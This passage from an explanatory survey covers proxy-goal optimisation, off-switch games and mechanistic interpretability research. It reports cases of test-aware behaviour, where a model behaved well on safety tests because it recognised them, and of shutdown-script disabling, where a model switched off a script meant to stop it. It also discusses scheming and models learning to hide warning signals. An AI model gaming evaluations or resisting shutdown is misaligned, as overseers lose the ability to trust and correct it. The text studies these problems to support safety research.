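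Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that some changes to their model prevent the harm. If the planner has to leave dose checks at 20 hours, it stops at a = 80, and every gain in its score is a real gain for patients. But this requires the planner to avoid disturbing things that nobody has named, which they admit is hard.

The person can also update the goal while the system runs. That alone guarantees nothing, because between two reviews the planner might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a. In the worst case, the person's best choice is to switch it off immediately. The result improves if the planner never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. The person can then name whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resources. With 80 hours spent on clarity and 20 on checking, another hour of checking adds about 1/20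 and another hour of clarity about 1/80, so the company should make checking the goal, then stop the planner at 50 and 50. To do this, the company has to notice what it neglected and still be able to change the goal. Wiener's worry about machines that act too fast for their makers to interrupt applies here.

The system could also be uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. Suppose the planner thinks a reorganisation has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a manager who always judges correctly is worth 6, because the manager stops the bad plans. If the manager is wrong 30% of the time, waiting is still worth 3, but at 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting immediately. A planner that is certain its plan is good gains nothing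 by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to more general beliefs and human errors, where deference still depends on how much the robot trusts its own judgement and the human's.

This gives a system a reason to accept correction without being forced. However, the uncertainty has to cover the right possibilities. If none of the goals the planner considers possible includes dose checks, its uncertainty about which goal is right won't protect them. More recent work applies the idea elsewhere. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) looks for conditions under which a system would neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the learned reward as uncertain during training.

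The simplest reply is to optimise mildly. A planner that stops at a = 80 does a lot of good with a bad goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call a general version of this "Goldilocks' Law". They proved, under a weak condition, that with even a little information about what people want, some proxy can do better than uninformed behaviour if it is optimised weakly enough. The proof doesn't establish how weak that is. The proxy score keeps rising after the true value has peaked, so designers need some independent measure of the true goal to know when to stop. Stopping early also means giving up whatever a stronger system could have achieved with a better goal.

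### Models trained on human text

Marklund and colleagues also argue that making a fixed goal safe for a very capable system would take a prohibitive amount of information. Their lower bound, in bits, is D/p, where p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, making the goal safe takes at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so human raters could hardly provide that many. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, far less than the text used to train a large language model.

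Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is actually vastly larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Nobody has measured either number. The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others. Human preferences are more regular than that. For example, someone who doesn't want to be poisoned in one situation won't want to be poisoned in almost any other.

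Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about a robot that pushes a fixed score about the state of the world towards its maximum. A model trained to predict human text learns to imitate what people write, so the theorem doesn't show that it will sacrifice whatever its designers forgot to mention. Marklund and colleagues set imitation apart because training by imitation evaluates actions rather than their outcomes. Human writing also discusses most of the things people value, so a reward model built from a language model may give some weight to dose checks even if no designer thought of them.

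Training on human text doesn't remove the problem, though. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were versions of GPT-3, a language model trained on human text, and strong optimisation still exploited their errors. Further training a model to get results, such as passing tests or completing tasks, also makes it more like the robot in the theorem. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, so the finished model isn't explicitly maximising any score. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might still behave as if it were.

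## How much of a network has been reverse engineered

Researchers have reverse engineered a few tiny networks almost completely, but only fragments of large language models. Reverse engineering a network means using its weights and activations to infer the procedure it carries out. Doing this for a large model could settle questions that tests of behaviour leave open, such as Marklund and colleagues' question of whether a finished model might act as if it were maximising a score.

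### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113. Counting starts again from zero after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had 512 neurons and, going by its published dimensions, roughly 226,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it became nearly perfect on the others too, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

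The network turned out to add by rotation. If someone turns a dial with 113 marks by *a* marks and then by *b* more, it points to the right answer, because the dial wraps round just as the sum does. The network represents a position on the dial by a cosine and a sine. Its first weights turn *a* into cos(w*a*) and sin(w*a*), and do the same for *b*, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. The middle of the network combines these using an identity from school trigonometry,

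cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and a matching one for the sine. The output weights then give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

One frequency would leave very little margin for error. With k = 14, a candidate that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would get 5 and the candidate that is 8 too high would get about 1.4.

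Waves in the weights could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network. When they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values computed from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. The output weights use ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

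This is very strong evidence for the explanation, although 79 neurons fitted the formulas less well. The explanation also showed the researchers that the rotation mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs stayed flat. Performance then jumped suddenly as the network shed its memorised answers. The researchers could follow this process but had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

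However, the network is a toy that does one task with an exact answer, and Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain it. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, adds that they could decode it only because they recognised the mathematics it used, Fourier analysis. There may be no equally tidy theory of good medical advice to recognise.

### Features that share neurons

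Most neurons in the addition network deal with a single frequency, but one neuron in a language model might respond to both French text and the names of painkillers. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Some argued in 2026 that single neurons are readable after all, but researchers more often look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. A feature usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. The parts of a circuit can therefore be features as well as neurons.

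According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features: "blood thinner", "painkiller" and "French text". It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only "blood thinner" is present, reading it gives 1 and reading either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The later neurons therefore detect the right feature, even though neither stored number stands for a single feature.

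Features interfere with each other when they occur together. A question about warfarin and ibuprofen contains both "blood thinner" and "painkiller", so the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads as only 0.5. If the question is also in French, the three features cancel out and both stored numbers are zero. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and most features are absent from most texts.

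### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the original network's activations x and gives each of many candidate features a strength fᵢ, which is zero or positive. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength: x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

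The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The two terms conflict. If a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives the feature a strength of 0.9, which leaves part of the activation unexplained.

To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most and guess what they have in common. But a network can contain information that it never uses, so they also need to change the feature and see how the output changes. *Circuit-tracer*, a software package described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lets them set a feature to any value and rerun the model. In the medical model, they could set the "blood thinner" feature to zero while leaving the word "warfarin" in the question. If the warning about ibuprofen disappeared,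 that would be good evidence that the model uses the feature to produce the warning.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a real example from Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who found features that seemed to be active only when a model knew facts about the person or thing in question. By changing these features, they could make the model invent facts when it didn't know the answer, or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

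A negative result is harder to interpret because networks often self-repair, meaning that other parts compensate when researchers remove one. A feature may therefore matter even if deleting it changes nothing. A positive result can also mislead if researchers set a feature far outside its normal range.

By mid-2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several recurring problems with the method. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and a specific feature can take over cases that a broader one should cover. The features also vary with the random numbers used to start the autoencoder's training. This last problem seems especially serious for reverse engineering, because if two autoencoders divide the same network differently, it isn't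 clear that either has found the network's own parts.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with disappointing results. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a detector built from a few readable features mostly failed to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Kramár and his colleagues on the team published these results in a 2025 progress update and said in its title that they were giving the method lower priority.

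In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that sparse autoencoders are useful for suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. This is a mixed result for safety. Developers want help finding unexpected flaws, but a tool that sometimes finds one can't show that there are no others.

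### Tracing steps through a substitute

A list of features doesn't explain how they produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes an attempt to trace how features affect one another by building a substitute for part of the network. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process it at each token. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the multi-layer perceptrons using more readable features. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output on a given prompt.

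Suppose that on the warfarin question "blood thinner" has a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "bleeding risk", while "painkiller" has a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.4. They contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the graph explains 3.2 units of input to "bleeding risk". If the actual input is 3.5, the remaining 0.3 is recorded in the graph as an error that nobody has interpreted.

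These errors add up. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, reports that the largest substitute's top choice for the next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for a particular prompt with a local replacement model, which adds the errors back in, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains. But the errors themselves remain unexplained. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to "warfarin".

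Anthropic's researchers felt that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Each graph covers only one prompt, so this doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model, and "satisfying" was their own judgement. A quarter is still a meaningful share for a method that works on large models, and researchers can test the steps in a graph by changing the features involved.

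### Building networks that are easier to read

Another option is to train a network from the start to be easy to reverse engineer. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Leo Gao describes the results in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

For comparison, he uses a well-known circuit from 2022, which a small language model uses to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The explanation of this simple behaviour involved over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and it didn't cover the perceptrons. In the weight-sparse models, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They checked each circuit by fixing everything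 outside it at its average value and confirming that the model still showed the behaviour. Many of these circuits are simple enough for a person to understand fully in a day.

These readable models, which have few connections, are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and Gao accepts that the method can't scale to the most advanced models. He also acknowledges that the comparison with 2022 isn't quite fair, because the earlier team explained an existing model, while his team trained new ones to be readable. He thinks the technique could be extended to existing models, perhaps by tying a sparse model to a small part of an ordinary one, but this is a guess.

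Gao also acknowledges that the field is far from complete explanations. In the strictest tests that he and others can think of, researchers replace parts of the network with what the explanation predicts and check whether performance holds up. Every existing method scores zero on these tests, so researchers use weaker ones. A circuit that passes a weaker test may still be right, but calling it "faithful" means less than it did for the addition network.

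### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that a model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the middle of the network affects the words the model may produce, now or later. If raising an activation by 0.1 raises the score of "bleeding" by 0.3 in one context and by 0.1 in another, the slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. The Anthropic team averaged slopes like these over a thousand prompts to get one matrix for each layer. Multiplying the activations at some point by this matrix, and then by the model's usual output weights, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out the model's general tendency to produce a word rather than the word's role in a single prompt.

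When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect, the lens's word lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team calls the representations the lens picks out the J-space. For example, Anthropic says the model can use its representation of "France" to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

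The team also tested a less obvious prediction. If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it behaves. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible words because the prediction could easily have failed.

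The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions can capture some longer phrases. Its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard the lens as approximate and incomplete, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. In two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, the lists included words such as "secretly" and "bias". Finding such a word is a good reason to investigate, but not finding one is weak evidence that a model is honest.

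The paper's title refers to a theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions. The paper takes no position on whether the model has any subjective experience. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, which begins to check the results outside Anthropic.

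### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the addition network, now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025, he and his colleagues announced that they had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. They now do "pragmatic" work, which starts from a safety problem and uses whatever method solves it, even one that explains very little.

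One of their reasons was slow progress. Superposition can spread a feature over several layers, and sparse autoencoders leave a large error that shows no sign of going away. Self-repair makes experiments hard to interpret. Models can also now write long chains of thought, pick words partly at random and use outside tools, which is a much more complicated procedure than predicting a single token. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that he sees no realistic way to understand enough of this complexity to give robust guarantees.

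The team had also seen simpler methods work. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. This raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, and the method didn't require a full account of how the model recognised tests.

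In another case, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but when researchers read the model's chain of thought, it suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they made clear in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied. Their explanation is convincing for this case because they tested it instead of taking the chain of thought at face value.

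The team judges its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for problems with future systems. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Goodhart's law applies to these tasks. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", but miss real deception. The team doesn't rule out that complete reverse engineering could succeed, but thinks an additional researcher can usually do more good elsewhere.

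### The case for continuing

Gao replies that partial methods give little warning before they fail. If developers don't know why a fix works, they can't tell which change to the model will break it. He also thinks understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to answer questions that behaviour alone doesn't settle, such as whether a model is scheming (hiding its real aims behind good behaviour). The Sonnet case gives him some support, since the tests had stopped measuring what Anthropic wanted them to. But it also supports Google DeepMind, because a crude method exposed the problem.

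Commenters on Gao's essay raised a more basic difficulty: being certain of the answer to even one question about a model means ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would change it, which seems to require understanding everything. If "full understanding" only means more reliable answers than before, it is hard to see how the goal differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that a model trained against a partial warning signal may learn to hide the signal, and that a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

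Some critics worry about how the pragmatic approach affects research. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that if every method has to beat simple baselines on a metric, the surviving work will be whatever improves the metric, whether or not it explains anything. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. A long-standing sceptic in the same discussion thinks the field's disappointment was entirely foreseeable.

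*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, says that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can observe everything inside them. This is a fair answer to the claim that understanding networks is hopeless. But biologists have developed many useful treatments without a complete account of a single cell, so the comparison doesn't show that we need a complete account of a network before we can put what we know to use.

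Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but he defends pursuing it as a large bet with a large payoff. He thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018, is a milestone within reach.

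## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Sparse autoencoders and OpenAI's sparse models both address the problem that a single neuron in an ordinary network often seems to be polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated meanings. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, that this problem is mostly an illusion and that researchers can study neurons directly. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He helped create the view he disputes, since he co-wrote the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous. He works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability, so it gains if people believe networks are readable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* puts the company's valuation in February at $1.25 billion.

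### Cats, cars and pool tables

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. It responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition.

Cammarata looked at the images again for what they had in common and decided that the neuron detects V shapes, which appear both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes inhibit it. It doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to the Hindustan Times.

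This is decent evidence, because nobody would have predicted pool tables from "cats and cars". But people are good at finding a common theme after the fact. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, then explains that they all come from Italy. Testing such an explanation requires new cases, such as Italian spectacles and kiwifruit from New Zealand.

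The V-shape explanation may also be incomplete. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary, reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If the neuron fires more strongly for a cat than for a bare V of the same size, it is responding to more than the V shape.

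Cammarata's general explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect more and more related things during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary. Another neuron mostly fired for "pr" but also for some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

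If superposition is the right explanation, researchers who know one thing a neuron responds to still know almost nothing about what else it responds to, so they first have to untangle the network with a second model. If recursive generalization is right, they can look for the other meanings near the one they know.

The old inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition was weak. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons alone don't show that superposition is the cause, and they cite 2024 work in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. This supports Cammarata's criticism but not his alternative. Cammarata also withdraws a second piece of evidence for superposition, a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. If the car feature were stored there in superposition, later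 neurons should recover it. He now believes that none of them do, and he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

### Retraining the old network

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

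He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to Cammarata, neurons in the smaller networks cover coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were correct, we would expect neurons in the small networks to mix unrelated things, because those networks have less room.

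If the result holds up, a network of this size doesn't need superposition to do this task. The result is weaker evidence about why the original network was hard to read, since the retrained one is a different network. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and found that even its least legible neurons had extended their responses to related things, but whether two things are related is again a matter of judgement. The result also concerns images, and language models have to store far more separate facts, so sharing neurons may be more useful in them.

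### What a pole is

Cammarata's most widely quoted numbers come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. About 90% of the model's "neuron poles" had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Many modern language models compute an activation by multiplying two numbers, one of which has passed through a function that is close to zero for negative inputs. If that number is 3 before this step and the other is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the other is −2, the activation is about −5.7. A neuron can therefore be strongly active at either pole and do something different at each.

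Counting poles gives a more favourable figure than counting neurons would. If one pole of a neuron responds to Colorado and the other to French verbs, each pole responds to only one thing, although the neuron as a whole responds to two unrelated things.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researchers stop counting it, and on how broad "one job" can be. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations also cover other voyages and steam engines. He says that the percentages change with these choices and that nobody should rely on them too heavily. In small samples he examined more closely, looking at strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

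Based on its published dimensions, Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, or 3.3 million poles. If the audit is representative, the small remainder still not understood amounts to between 66,000 and 131,000 poles.

### From 1.7% to 70%

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata started a project to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference.

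The two figures, however, measure different things. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron with one clear meaning would fail this test if the description was clumsy or the prediction was poor. The new figure comes from using much better AI tools to judge whether a neuron has one main meaning. That judgment doesn't require predicting the neuron's activations well.

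Comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B is even worse, because both the model and the test change. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in a round-up on his blog, thezvi, where he calls the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places. The GPT-2 XL comparison at least keeps the network the same, so the old figure must have reflected both the network and the limits of the 2023 method. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 procedure would show how much of the increase is real.

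### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on 10 November 2026. All five authors, including Cammarata, are from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the neurons in such a model belong to small groups called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few experts for each token.

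The team first tested how many activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. A neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

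The test shows that researchers can ignore most weak activations when they study how the model handles ordinary text, but it shows much less about rare behaviour. If removing the weak activations ruined the model's predictions on one token in a million, adding 10 to the loss there, the average loss would rise by 0.00001. Nobody would notice that beside a rise of 0.06.

Next, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's activity into "modes" according to what it does in the network. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is about Colorado but has a rare "tornado" mode. This approach is better than asking a person whether a set of texts looks similar, because it relies on what the network does with the activation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some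 neurons really are polysemantic.

Their remaining tests concern descriptions that AI agents wrote for the neurons. A second model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy. The description "Colorado" would score well even if the neuron responded to every state in the Rocky Mountains, because random text rarely mentions any of them. Accuracy of 95% also means less when a neuron seldom fires. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the second model misjudges 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, there will be about 53 false alarms for every correct detection.

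The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's description alone. This reversed 73% of the damage that the test could reverse. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that was reversible, the simulation would reverse about 0.006. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what strong activations do. It doesn't show that someone could replace thousands of neurons at once with their descriptions, because the errors might add up.

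The team also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such text confirms that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, but other things may drive it too.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, praised the work but asked whether the test data include the kind of behaviour people want interpretability to catch. Developers worry most about what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. A description of a neuron that works on ordinary text might miss the one context in which the neuron does something harmful.

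### How other researchers reacted

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, and Ball, who also works at OpenAI, was nearly as enthusiastic. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that the excitement came largely from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. Ball was more careful in his own essay than in his first reaction, writing that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows.

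Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but, according to IBTimes UK, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata holds that a neuron with two or three meanings is one neuron with a few meanings grouped together because the network treats them as similar. The dispute is partly about words. The simulation test avoids some of it by checking whether a description predicts the neuron's activations, regardless of what the neuron is called.

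Nanda's other objection seems more important. He argues that a correct label for every neuron, like a list of features, might still not give a complete picture. In his example in the Hindustan Times, a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The two labels don't show how later neurons combine the two neurons' signals.

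Cammarata expects each explained neuron to make others easier to explain, as in a jigsaw puzzle, because it limits what its neighbours could be doing. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most, such as those behind deception. He calls the last step of his argument, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

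Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, replied with a parable and didn't accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky became only slightly less pessimistic.

### From neurons to circuits

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, had already begun to connect readable neurons in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. When a model had to work out a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons carried the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer. These results are stronger evidence than a label, although both tasks are narrow and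 the researchers knew in advance what steps to look for.

Cammarata's essay gives a similar example. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When an 18-neuron "Lion King" group is removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" falls to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined what such a demonstration can establish, using smaller models and his own groups of 12 neurons. In one experiment, a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons the activations they had on other capital questions, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same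 for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on. The experiment gave no sign that this signal held facts about particular capitals, such as Paris.

For two-step questions like the *Lion King* riddle, Yavuz copied activations from a question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as "Simba". This made the model prefer the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases across three models. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question in one model, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each switch the preference. A group that changes the answer is therefore not necessarily the only explanation or the smallest one. Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons and doesn't claim to refute the result.

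Readable neurons may not make learned features redundant either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features in transcoders, the relatives of sparse autoencoders used in circuit tracing, are essentially single neurons. This supports Cammarata, since training the transcoder partly just recovered neurons the original model already had. The other features varied with the random numbers used to start training, but they captured many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents.

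### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper come from one model. On 28 November, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* on LessWrong, describing a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. They allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons it had to keep per token. The post has not been peer reviewed.

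In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
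| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Describing each of 286,000 neurons in ten words would take almost 3 million words for a single token. Nobody could read that much, however clear each description was, although software might search it. Explaining one behaviour can take far fewer neurons, such as the 100 used to explain verb agreement.

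Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit on the rise is stricter for them in absolute terms. The loss can rise by 0.087 in a model that starts at 3, but by only 0.058 in one that starts at 2.

The group also questioned the Goodfire paper's figure of 7.8% of activations kept. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting it raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss, which is still sparse but less so than 7.8%.

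In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group found that neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. An expert that receives mostly punctuation will contain neurons that respond only to punctuation. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model. The router there depends much less on which token it is handling, so it may not have the same effect on how selective neurons look.

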